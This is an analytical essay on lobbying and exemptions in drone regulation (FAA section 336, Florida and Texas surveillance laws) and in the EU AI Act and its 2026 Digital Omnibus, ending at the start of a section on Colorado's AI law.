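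The FAA also decided that operators had to see the aircraft with their own eyes. That excluded pilots who wore goggles showing live video from the aircraft's camera, a practice that at least one community-based organisation allowed. The agency read Congress's bar on new rules narrowly too, as blocking rules specifically about model aircraft but not general rules for all aircraft, such as limits on flying over Washington.

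Three sets of opponents asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the interpretation, according to *Petitions Challenge FAA Order on Model Aircraft and Drone Rules* (2014), an alert from the law firm Wiley. They were the AMA, the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents universities, and a group of drone businesses that included the investment fund UAS America Fund. Between them they challenged the exclusion of commercial flying and the ban on goggles, among other points. The FAA was still reviewing public comments on the interpretation in June 2018, four months before Congress repealed the underlying section of law.

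### Two rulings on one hobbyist's complaints

In December 2015 the FAA ordered all owners of small unmanned aircraft, including hobbyists, to register. They had to pay $5, supply their names and addresses, and mark each aircraft with an identification number. The penalties for failing to register included fines and up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule and argued the case himself. The FAA replied that federal law had always required aircraft to register and that it had merely stopped excusing hobbyists. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument because the FAA had never applied the requirement to model aircraft and had now created a new system of fees and penalties. The court struck down the rule as it applied to model aircraft. It accepted the FAA's point that registration might improve safety, but said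 only Congress could remove the exemption.

Congress restored the registration rule later that year, in a defence spending law, but left the rest of section 336 in place, so the FAA still could not make other new rules for hobbyists who met the five conditions.

Taylor also challenged the FAA's 2016 rule for small drones, known as Part 107, which requires operators to hold a remote pilot certificate and limits where and when they fly. He argued that the agency had no power over any recreational model aircraft. In July 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected his claim in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The 2012 law gave the FAA power over unmanned aircraft in general, and section 336 protected only hobbyists who met all five conditions.

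A hobbyist who flew a drone in a park and had never heard of any organisation's safety guidelines did not meet the second condition, and so had to follow Part 107, just as a company would. *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, a 2018 article by Wiley, noted that many new owners assumed section 336 protected them even if they did not follow the AMA's procedures.

### Who wanted hobbyists covered

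The number of hobbyists had also grown far beyond the AMA's membership, which was about 200,000 in 2018. More than 873,000 hobbyist owners had registered with the FAA by the end of 2017.

On 4 April 2018, the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade association, asked Congress to repeal section 336 and let the FAA regulate hobbyists under a revised Part 107. In its press release, *Hobbyist and Model Aircraft Should be Regulated by the FAA* (2018), it argued that drones were now delivering packages and spraying crops in the same airspace as hobbyists, so everyone needed common rules. Its members included CNN, Ford and a petrochemical industry association, according to PJ Media's *CNN-Member Commercial Drone Group Wants to Kill Regulation Exemption for Hobby Drones* (2018). Amazon's drone delivery business, which was not a member, had also sought to put hobbyists under the same FAA rules, DroneDJ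 reported.

When the telephone companies asked Congress in 1994 to extend the wiretap law, they wanted it to cover competitors who might otherwise have lower costs. Drone companies didn't compete with hobbyists, but the hobbyists' exemption was delaying rules that the companies needed. Federal officials wanted every drone to identify itself remotely before they would allow routine flights over people or beyond the operator's sight. Section 336 prevented the FAA from requiring this of exempt hobbyists, so the companies could not expand until the FAA could regulate the hobbyists. Walden (2019), testifying to Congress for the Small UAV Coalition, another association of drone companies, said in *Statement of Gregory S. Walden* that an informal hold on FAA drone rules had lasted since December 2016.

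The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) accepted that section 336 might need "some tweaks" and that remote identification made sense for more sophisticated drones. In its *AMA Response to Commercial Drone Alliance*, it objected to for-profit companies dictating a law that would abolish part of the hobby, and added that its own oversight saved the FAA work. The oversight argument held for members who followed the AMA's code, but not for the far larger number of owners who had never joined.

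### Whether the drone companies caused the repeal

The bill that the House passed that spring included two competing amendments. Representative Mark Sanford's amendment created a separate category of recreational drones that the FAA could regulate, but allowed no new rule for simpler model aircraft except registration. Representative Peter DeFazio's amendment let the FAA apply general rules on remote identification, safety and security to every drone, including hobbyists' drones.

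The final law followed DeFazio's amendment. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, repeats the amendment's wording on rules "generally applicable to unmanned aircraft" almost exactly and omits Sanford's extra category. The same law repealed section 336 and took effect on 5 October 2018.

The Commercial Drone Alliance's request matches the repeal, but several others had asked for similar changes. In February 2018 the pilots' union ALPA (2018), the trade association Airlines for America and the air traffic controllers' union jointly asked Congress to give the FAA full authority over hobby drones, because they feared collisions with airliners. A 2017 bill summarised by Rupprecht Law had proposed registration, an online safety course for hobbyists and a public list of community-based organisations.

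The FAA also lobbied on its own behalf. *FAA Pushes for Repeal of Section 336* (McNabb, 2018) reports that in July 2018 Angela Stubblefield, a senior FAA security official, told a House committee that section 336 was the "fundamental barrier" to universal registration and remote identification. DeFazio argued at the same event against any third category of operator. Because airlines, unions and the regulator were on the same side, the drone companies' influence rates no higher than a match. The companies had also asked for hobbyists to be placed under Part 107, but Congress gave hobbyists a separate set of conditions.

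The Small UAV Coalition (2018) welcomed the agreed text on 24 September, saying that it had worked with the committees and that the government could now lift its hold on drone rules. The AMA had asked its members to phone lawmakers in defence of section 336 (McNabb, 2018), but the effort failed.

### What replaced section 336

A hobbyist can still fly without a Part 107 certificate, but must meet eight conditions instead of five. The main differences are these:

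| | Senate amendment, 2011 | Section 336, 2012 | Replacement, 2018, as amended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt purposes | Recreation, sport, competition, academic | Hobby or recreation | Recreation, including some educational and research flights |
| Safety guidelines | From a nationwide community-based organisation | Same | From a community-based organisation, developed in coordination with the FAA |
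| Airspace | No added limit | Notify airports within five miles | Get permission near airports, stay below 400 feet elsewhere |
| Registration and test | None | None | Both |
| New FAA rules | Barred | Barred | Allowed if they apply to drones generally |

*FAA Reauthorization Explained* (McNabb, 2018), written before Congress passed the law, identified the knowledge test and the registration requirement as significant changes for hobbyists. The AMA kept a role because flyers must still follow a community-based organisation's guidelines, but it now needs the FAA's recognition. The 2012 law had described an organisation that the FAA would have to accept, whereas since 2018 the FAA has published the criteria and decided which organisations meet them.

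### Remote identification and flying fields

*House Hearing on FAA Reauthorization Focuses on UAS Implementation Delays* reports that the FAA's deputy administrator told a House hearing in 2019 that the agency had to rework its planned rule on remote identification after the repeal. In May 2019, groups including the Commercial Drone Alliance, Airlines for America, ALPA and associations for the oil, gas and chemical industries called remote identification essential to safe airspace in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019).

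Hobbyists now have to comply with the remote identification rule too. *Understanding the Requirements for Recreational Flyers*, a course that the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) hosts, lists remote identification among their duties, but the AMA had asked for it to apply only above some level of weight and capability.

The concession for hobbyists applies only in certain places. The 2018 law let hobbyists arrange fixed flying sites with air traffic officials, and Walden expected that drones there might not need identification equipment. The FAA's rule created "FAA-Recognized Identification Areas", where people may fly without it. In 2024 Congress told the agency to set up a process for approving fixed sites and to give priority to applications for identification areas at those sites. A club can fly old hand-built planes from its own recognized field without fitting transmitters, but a member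 who takes the same plane to a public park cannot fly it there without one.

### Why a purpose was hard to regulate

Section 336 suited the hobby as it was before mass-market drones, when most people who flew for fun were enthusiasts with model planes. It was then fairly easy to guess a flight's purpose from the aircraft and the field. Once hobbyists, estate agents and farmers could all buy the same drone, an air traffic controller who saw one near a runway could not tell which rules its owner had to follow.

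Cheap drones also brought in hundreds of thousands of owners from outside the organised community that Congress had agreed to exempt. Those who followed no organisation's guidelines were legally subject to Part 107, but many of them assumed that flying for fun was enough to exempt them.

The 2018 law relies less on a flyer's purpose. Purpose still determines whether someone needs a pilot's certificate, where an occasional mistake does limited damage. But drones must identify themselves regardless of purpose, because a system for spotting unknown drones fails if a large group can legally remain unknown. An exception for flying fields is workable because a police officer can see where a drone is flying but can't see the flyer's purpose.

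Users whose purpose falls between business and leisure have kept asking to be covered by the exemption. Congress removed academic flying from it in 2012, and the universities' association went to court two years later. In 2018 Congress declared that a university's educational and research flights count as recreational, a definition broad enough to include drone flights for federally sponsored research. The provision now also covers schools, Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps programmes and courses that community-based organisations charter. The universities' association and the AMA, which ran science projects for students, both had an interest in this change, but either or neither may have been responsible for it.

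## Drone rules that began with government users

The federal dispute over hobby drones was mostly about air safety, but state legislators worried more about the drones' cameras. Florida restricted police drones in 2013 and extended its law to private persons two years later. Texas covered private persons from the first draft of its 2013 law and then exempted a long list of users. Both states exempted estate agents and power companies but not news photographers.

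### Florida starts with the police

Florida's 2013 Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act barred law enforcement agencies from using drones to gather evidence or other information. Police could still use one with a warrant, to counter a credible terrorist threat, or when they reasonably suspected that they had to act quickly, for example to save a life. Prosecutors could not use evidence gathered in breach of the law.

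The Florida Sheriffs' Association opposed the bill (Lopez, 2013). A captain from the Orange County sheriff's office told a Senate committee that he could support it only with an exemption for crowd control. When legislators returned to the law in 2015, it still had no such exemption.

The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2015) pointed out that the law did not restrict surveillance by private actors. One manufacturer estimated that Americans had already bought more than 500,000 personal drones. The Senate's staff warned that a drone could follow someone for days, and suggested that an employer, an insurance company or a private detective might want to use one this way. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, would offer no protection because it generally restrains only the government.

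Senator Dorothy Hukill's bill, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to surveillance by a drone* (2015), extended the law beyond the police to any "person, a state agency, or a political subdivision", including companies and individuals. Without written consent, they could not use a camera drone to record private property, or people on it, with the intent to conduct surveillance. The ban applied where people had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the bill presumed if nobody at ground level could lawfully see them. The police still faced a stricter rule, which barred them from using a drone to gather any information unless an exception applied.

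### How Florida's exemptions grew

As filed, Hukill's bill kept the three exceptions from 2013 and added none for any trade. Legislators added six in about a month:

| Version in 2015 | Exemptions added |
|---|---|
| Judiciary Committee, March | Businesses and professions licensed by the state; property appraisers valuing land for tax |
| Appropriations Committee, April | Electric, water and gas utilities |
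| Enacted | Aerial mapping; cargo delivery; images a drone needs to fly safely |

The exemption for licensed businesses was the broadest. It covered any reasonable task within the terms of a state licence, so a licensed roofing contractor could inspect a roof. It did not apply to professions licensed to gather information about people's identity, habits, movements or character, a description that fits private investigators. Senator Simpson had proposed the same wording in the Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2015), and withdrew his proposal on 24 March, when the committee's own version included that wording.

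*New Florida law complicates drone use* (Hawkins, 2015) reports that estate agents benefited from the law's exemption but does not indicate that they had asked for it. A lawyer told Hawkins that, even with the exemption, an agent photographing 858 First Street could not also capture 856. Agents still needed the FAA's permission for commercial flights, and the first one to get it had waited 170 days.

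There is a little more evidence for the utilities. On 10 April the Florida Electric Cooperatives Association (FECA 2015) listed the drone bills among its priorities and told members that the Senate had amended Hukill's bill to conform to a utility exemption in the House version. By 1 May FECA was calling the exemption "good news", but it did not claim to have written or requested it. Without a dated request, this does not count as a match.

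Florida let utilities use drones for operations and maintenance "for the purpose of maintaining utility system reliability and integrity", a phrase Texas had used two years earlier. The two exemptions also list inspection, vegetation and the siting of facilities in the same order. Someone evidently copied the Texas text, perhaps a utility lobbyist, though it could have been a legislative drafter.

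The final text of the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to surveillance by a drone* (2015) has no exemption for journalism, and reporters could not rely on its business exemption because they do not need a state licence to work. WFSU's *Drone Policy Added To State Surveillance Laws* (2015) reports that Senator Darren Soto asked Hukill why her bill lacked the journalism exemption that he said South Carolina had, and she replied that she had considered one.

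### Texas covers everyone, then makes a list

As introduced, Representative Lance Gooden's Texas bill made it a crime for anyone, not just government users, to capture an image with a drone without the express consent of whoever owned or occupied the property shown. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. 912*, which compares that text with the committee's rewrite, shows that the original included defences for police with a warrant, firefighters and border enforcement, among others, but none for any trade.

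The Texas House's *Witness List* (2013) for 26 March shows that the Chinese drone maker DJI and the National Press Photographers Association testified against the bill. Boeing, the Texas Association of Broadcasters, several police departments and the state's association of licensed investigators registered opposition without testifying. Neither the estate agents' association nor the drone industry's main trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), appears on the list.

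A few associations supported the bill. The Exotic Wildlife Association registered in favour, probably because the bill would protect ranchers from other people's cameras.

The committee then limited the crime to people who intended to monitor or conduct surveillance. It exempted university research, federal drone test sites and the military. It also exempted licensed real estate brokers marketing a property, provided nobody in the image was identifiable. Two people from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi had registered as neutral on the bill, so they may have prompted the research exemption, but the witness list does not show what they requested.

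The House added more exemptions on the floor, according to the Texas Observer's *At Deadline, Anti-Drone Bill Flies Through House*. One amendment, published by the Texas Legislature, listed eight uses, including oil pipeline safety, port security, cattle ranching, land surveying and air shows. Members rejected another amendment that would have exempted all legitimate police work.

The Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2013) shows that the electric utility Oncor was registered in favour of the bill by the Senate hearing on 13 May. The House had by then added an exemption for utilities. The press and broadcasters, who still had no exemption, testified against the bill again.

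The two chambers then sent the bill to a committee of negotiators, which normally settles only their disagreements. A resolution published by the Texas House (2013) let this committee rewrite the list of lawful uses even where the chambers agreed. Of the eight uses in the floor amendment, only pipeline and rig safety and port security kept their own headings. Because the negotiators could rewrite the list, it is harder to trace any entry to a particular request.

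### Who the two laws exempted

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Privacy Act* ended up with 19 lawful uses for drones. Some depend on the user, such as a broker or a university, and others on the purpose, such as fighting a fire, or on the place. For example, anyone could film property within 25 miles of the US border.

Florida exempted a broad class of licensed businesses, while Texas named trades and tasks one at a time. The difference matters most to trades that nobody thought to mention:

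| User filming private property | Florida, 2015 | Texas, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent with a listing | Exempt within the terms of the licence | Exempt if nobody is identifiable |
| Electric or gas utility | Exempt for listed tasks | Exempt for listed tasks |
| Licensed roofing contractor | Exempt within the terms of the licence | No trade exemption; can rely on the owner's consent |
| Parcel carrier | Exempt if it follows FAA rules | No trade exemption |
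| University researcher | No specific exemption | Exempt |
| Private investigator | Outside the licensed-business exemption | No trade exemption |
| News photographer | No exemption | No exemption |

A user without an exemption did not automatically break either law, because both required an intent to conduct surveillance. Florida's law defined surveillance, but Texas's did not. A news photographer in Texas could legally film a protest in a public square, since the act allowed images of public property and the people on it. It was much less clear whether filming a private refinery from the air counted as surveillance.

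The nature of each group's work offers a simpler explanation than lobbying for who won an exemption from the Texas bill. Estate agents, utilities and pipeline companies mostly film buildings and equipment, so legislators could exempt them without giving up much privacy, while reporters and investigators often film people. A press exemption would also have required legislators to decide who counts as the press, whereas estate agents have licences. Visible lobbying does not explain the exemptions, because press groups opposed the bill at both hearings and got none, while estate agents got one without appearing on either witness list, though they may have asked in private.

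A separate clause says that the act does not apply to making, distributing or selling drones. Neither the original bill nor the first committee version had it. The clause suited DJI and Boeing, which had both opposed the bill, but it probably changed little, because the act's crimes concerned capturing and using images.

### Lower damages in Texas

Business groups had more visible success with the right to sue. Texans for Lawsuit Reform testified against the bill in the House, arguing that this right was too broad. The business lobby TCJL reported that both groups were working with Gooden on changes.

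The original bill set a penalty of $1,000 for each image and made a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. The enacted law set a penalty of $5,000 for all the images captured in one episode, or $10,000 for disclosing or using them, and awarded fees to whichever side won. Someone who took 500 photographs of a neighbour's garden and did not disclose or use them would have owed $500,000 under the bill and $5,000 under the law.

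Texans for Lawsuit Reform had moved from opposed to neutral by the Senate hearing. Its objection, the reported negotiations and its change of position are stronger evidence of influence than a match between its wishes and the final text alone, though no official credited the group. As in Illinois a decade later, associations from different industries could all support a limit on damages.

### Additions to the Texas list, and the photographers' lawsuit

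When a law lists specific trades, those left out have a reason to return to the legislature and ask to be added. In 2017 Texas legislators considered adding telecommunications providers and insurers, according to the House Research Organization. The list in FindLaw's *Texas Government Code*, last updated in January 2024, ends with an entry for insurance companies, which covers underwriting and claims work and requires the drone's operator to have FAA authorisation.

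Another 2017 bill, SB 838, would have replaced this case-by-case approach for business. According to an analysis published by the Texas Legislature, it would have exempted anyone with FAA authorisation to fly a drone commercially, as long as they complied with the terms of that authorisation. The analysis gave the example of delivery companies that wanted to keep photographs as proof of delivery.

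AUVSI's Texas chapter testified for SB 838. AT&T, the insurer USAA, a national association of mutual insurers and the Texas Press Association registered in favour, according to the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2017). The bill offered newspapers much of what they had failed to win in 2013, without requiring anyone to define the press. It apparently did not become law, since the statute has a separate entry for insurers, which a general exemption for authorised operators would have made unnecessary.

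The National Press Photographers Association also challenged the Texas law in court before the state had enforced it against the photographers. In October 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the law was not unconstitutional on its face, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The court did not rule out that a particular prosecution could violate free speech or basic fairness.

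## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models, open models and national security

Texas listed the drone users it wanted to exempt, whereas the EU's AI Act began with a list of uses to regulate closely, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has strict duties, while one that sells a chess program has almost none. This approach worked less well for general-purpose models, which have many possible uses, and national governments objected to the Act covering security work. Those governments had the clearest influence on how the 2024 law handled both subjects. The role of trade associations is better documented in the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, which took machinery makers out of the Act's direct rules.

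### Four texts in three years

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position on the draft. The three then negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues. According to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* dates the final votes to March and May 2024. The law entered into force in August 2024.

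| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Enacted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Some high-risk duties, after a later act had specified them | Duties on developers of "foundation models" | Basic duties for most, tougher duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Military and security uses | Military excluded | Military, defence and national security excluded | Military excluded | Military, defence and national security excluded |
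| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |

The Council also limited the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning or through "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", to separate AI from simpler software (Council of the EU, 2022). It added a filter so that a system with a listed use would not count as high-risk if it was unlikely to cause serious harm.

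Six days before ministers adopted this text, BusinessEurope (2022), which represents national business federations, praised the Council's decisions on both points, though it remained "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction. The statement shows that the edits suited BusinessEurope's members, but it is not a request for them, so it does not count as a match.

### Models without a fixed use

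The Council's position postponed deciding how to regulate general-purpose models. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to them, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written a further act explaining how. Until then, developers could not have known what they had to do.

Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. ChatGPT came out a week before the Council adopted its position, too late to affect it, but Parliament had another six months to respond.

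Negotiators settled less controversial parts of the law in four trilogues between June and October 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Individual companies had made similar arguments. Mistral, a French model developer, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. France and Germany both had young model developers that they hoped would compete with American ones, so their governments had their own reason to object. The similarity between the companies' and governments' positions therefore does not show that either company changed a government's mind, and it is not evidence about trade associations.

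The December agreement kept binding duties but made them light for most models. The final text, published after Parliament's vote (Council of the EU, 2024), requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It partly met the three governments' preference for codes by letting developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

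Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Neither the Council's 2022 position nor Parliament's 2023 position contained a compute threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, but it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

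The Commission can change the threshold, but Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. According to the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The FCC extended the US wiretap law to broadband without giving Congress any such veto. A company that wants a higher threshold in the EU has to persuade the Commission first, but a company that wants to stop a lower one can lobby all three institutions.

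### Relief for open models

The developer of an open model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run and modify it. Parliament's 2023 position exempted many open-source components but expressly kept foundation models covered. The final law exempts some developers of these models from preparing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, provided that the licence allows people to use, change and share it and that the parameters and basic information about the model are public. These developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training.

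The relief stops at the systemic-risk tier. Three hypothetical models show the effect:

| Model | Technical documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Testing and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained with 10^24 operations | Required | Required | Not required |
| Open, trained with 10^24 operations | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Open, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | Required | Required | Required, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk |

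A developer can lose the exemption by training a larger model, even if it keeps the same licence. The exemption mostly helps smaller developers and large companies' smaller models.

Under another clause, a company that supplies a component for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical help it will provide. Publishers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If a start-up builds an exam-marking system on an open general-purpose model, the model's developer can still have to make such an agreement with the start-up.

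### Small firms and the models they build on

*What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) lists what ACT, an association that represents small technology companies, won and lost in the Digital Omnibus. Speaking for members that build "on or with" general-purpose models, ACT regretted that the rules for these models had not received the "breathing room" given to high-risk systems. Many small software companies build on models that much larger companies trained, so they could gain from a law that placed most duties on the model's developer, but ACT's list does not include heavier duties for the largest developers.

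Easing the rules for every model developer could even have hurt some of these members. A company that turns a general AI system into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the high-risk duties, and to meet them it needs information that only the original developer has. The Act requires the original developer to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing. The 2026 amendments added fines for failing to do so.

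The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A large developer can put this condition in its terms of use. The small company would then have to either stay out of high-risk uses or take on the duties without a right to the developer's help.

### National security and the police

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a proposal from ECNL, a group that works on the law governing non-profits. The draft had no exclusion for national security. A compromise text from the Council of the EU added one later that year, citing the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

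ECNL wanted to amend the scope clause so that the law would adequately protect fundamental rights, but the Council kept its exclusion. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the exemptions for the military, defence and national security reflected "the will of a number of Member States". That report and the Council's explanation both credit the change to governments. Governments vote in the Council, so they did not need an association to represent them.

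The enacted exclusion applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them, so a private contractor can benefit. In Illinois, a contractor's exemption from the biometric privacy law depends instead on working for a state or local government body. If a company sells image-analysis software to both an army and a city police force, it cannot rely on the AI Act's exclusion for the police version.

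The Council and Parliament also disagreed about police use of live face recognition in public places. The Council wanted to specify the purposes for which police could use it. Parliament's position removed the exceptions that permitted it (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Parliament would have allowed police to identify people in recorded footage only when prosecuting serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation.

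The final law returned to a ban with exceptions. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They need approval from a court or independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them.

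This ban applies only to law enforcement. It does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters, although EU data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules can still apply. San Francisco also restricted public users and did not restrict shops, but its ordinance has no equivalent list of permitted police searches.

### How machinery left the direct rules

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Most high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply were not going to be ready by then. Industry associations asked for more time and used the opportunity to reopen the question of which actors the Act should cover.

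Much of the argument concerned Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and its safety requirements reach manufacturers only when the EU writes them into the product law. Moving a law from Section A to Section B means the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to its manufacturers, even though the wording of the duties stays the same.

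In December 2025 the Commission proposed this move for medical devices in a separate health bill. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the same treatment for every product in Section A, naming machinery and radio equipment in particular. In its position paper *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026), it also urged legislators to pass the delay separately, arguing that the August deadline would otherwise push them to accept a quick deal with few substantive changes.

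During the negotiations, VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, insisted that "at least" the Machinery Regulation had to move from Section A to Section B. It preferred the original provisions to a complicated compromise. In March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a joint statement complaining of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" for makers of machinery, medical technology and radio equipment.

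The Council resisted Parliament's wish to move product laws to Section B. Talks broke down over the issue in April, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. In early May the negotiators agreed to move only machinery.

DIGITALEUROPE claimed some of the credit for the change. Its press release of 7 May, also called *AI omnibus* (2026), linked the change to industry proposals, including a letter that it led and more than 50 associations signed. "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry," its director general said. The association estimated that a typical small manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year, based on a report from the German AI Association and a venture capital firm's institute.

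VDMA specified which section the Machinery Regulation should leave and which it should join, and the enacted law makes exactly that move. The European Commission probably had not planned this, since the title of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) does not mention the Machinery Regulation among the laws to amend, while the enacted law's title does.

Pressure from Germany's government is the main rival explanation. The government pushed hard to limit the Act's effect on industry, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives the month before the deal that he would seek exemptions for industrial AI where possible, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Siemens, a German manufacturer, was also campaigning in its own name against "double regulation". The associations may have persuaded Merz, or he may have acted on what companies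 told him directly.

A clear request was not enough for medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for a sectoral approach from the beginning, DIGITALEUROPE supported it, and the Commission had already proposed it, but the devices stayed in Section A. Legislators may have found this easier because they could still use the health bill for a sectoral approach, though the result also fits the view that machinery had a stronger sponsor.

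Machinery makers will still face some AI safety rules, which the Commission has until August 2028 to add to the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Without a record of the failure, neither the driver nor a safety representative could establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

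### Who else gained relief

Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Set against the associations' requests, the results were uneven:

| Group | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery makers | Move to Section B (VDMA, DIGITALEUROPE) | Granted |
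| Medical device makers | Move to Section B (MedTech Europe, DIGITALEUROPE) | Refused, but high-risk rules wait until August 2028 |
| Radio equipment makers | Move to Section B (DIGITALEUROPE) | Refused, but fewer devices count as high-risk |
| Developers and deployers of AI for hiring, credit and similar uses | Fixed start in December 2027 (DIGITALEUROPE) | Granted |
| Companies just above the small-business limit | Small firms' concessions (ACT) | Largely granted |
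| Developers and deployers of generative AI | Twelve months' grace on transparency duties (DIGITALEUROPE) | Four months, only for developers' duty to mark content from existing systems |
| General-purpose model developers | Relief from duties already in force (ACT) | Refused |

DIGITALEUROPE's request for fixed dates was the easiest to grant, because by the April talks Parliament and the Council already agreed on the timeline. The Commission had proposed the same dates but wanted the power to bring the rules forward once standards were ready. DIGITALEUROPE objected that this left companies dependent on the Commission's judgment. On transparency, the association got less than the Commission had proposed, which was six months for developers.

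Radio equipment makers gained from a narrower definition of "high-risk". A product no longer counts as high-risk merely because it needs an outside assessment for something other than health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals. The Omnibus also excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control from the definition of "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people. Like the changed definition that removed the museum from the invented face-scanning rule, both edits keep the duties the same but apply them to fewer products.

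ACT says it pushed directly for the concessions to companies that had outgrown the small-business category but had fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. These companies can now file simpler documentation, get priority access to supervised testing programmes and face lower maximum fines. The Commission had already defined this size category in a 2025 recommendation, so ACT's account shows that the outcome matches what it sought, but not that its lobbying caused it. The AI Act still covers these companies, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many of the substantive requirements remain.

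The same is true of the delay, which is why Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". But for some older systems, the new dates decide whether the rules apply. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, so companies have gained sixteen more months to sell hiring or credit-scoring systems under that exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

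The Omnibus widened coverage in one area. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps and general image generators that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

The largest model developers received no delay, but their supervision changed. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, now generally supervises that system. The office can inspect the company's premises and, if the company refuses to cooperate, impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

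## AI decision systems in Colorado, Texas and California

From 2024, several US states tried to regulate some AI uses that the EU had classed as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or borrowers. A law on hiring software can affect any organisation that hires people, whereas a bill on frontier models affects a handful of developers, so associations from almost every industry had a reason to argue about coverage. Colorado kept private companies under its law but cut their duties, while Texas dropped most duties on the private sector and kept several on government. California's privacy regulator narrowed its definitions, and a broader bill in the state legislature stalled.

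### Colorado's 2024 act and its delays

Colorado's first act, SB 24-205, applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but worried that its complexity would drive technology companies away. He asked Congress for a national law that would preempt the states' rules, according to National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

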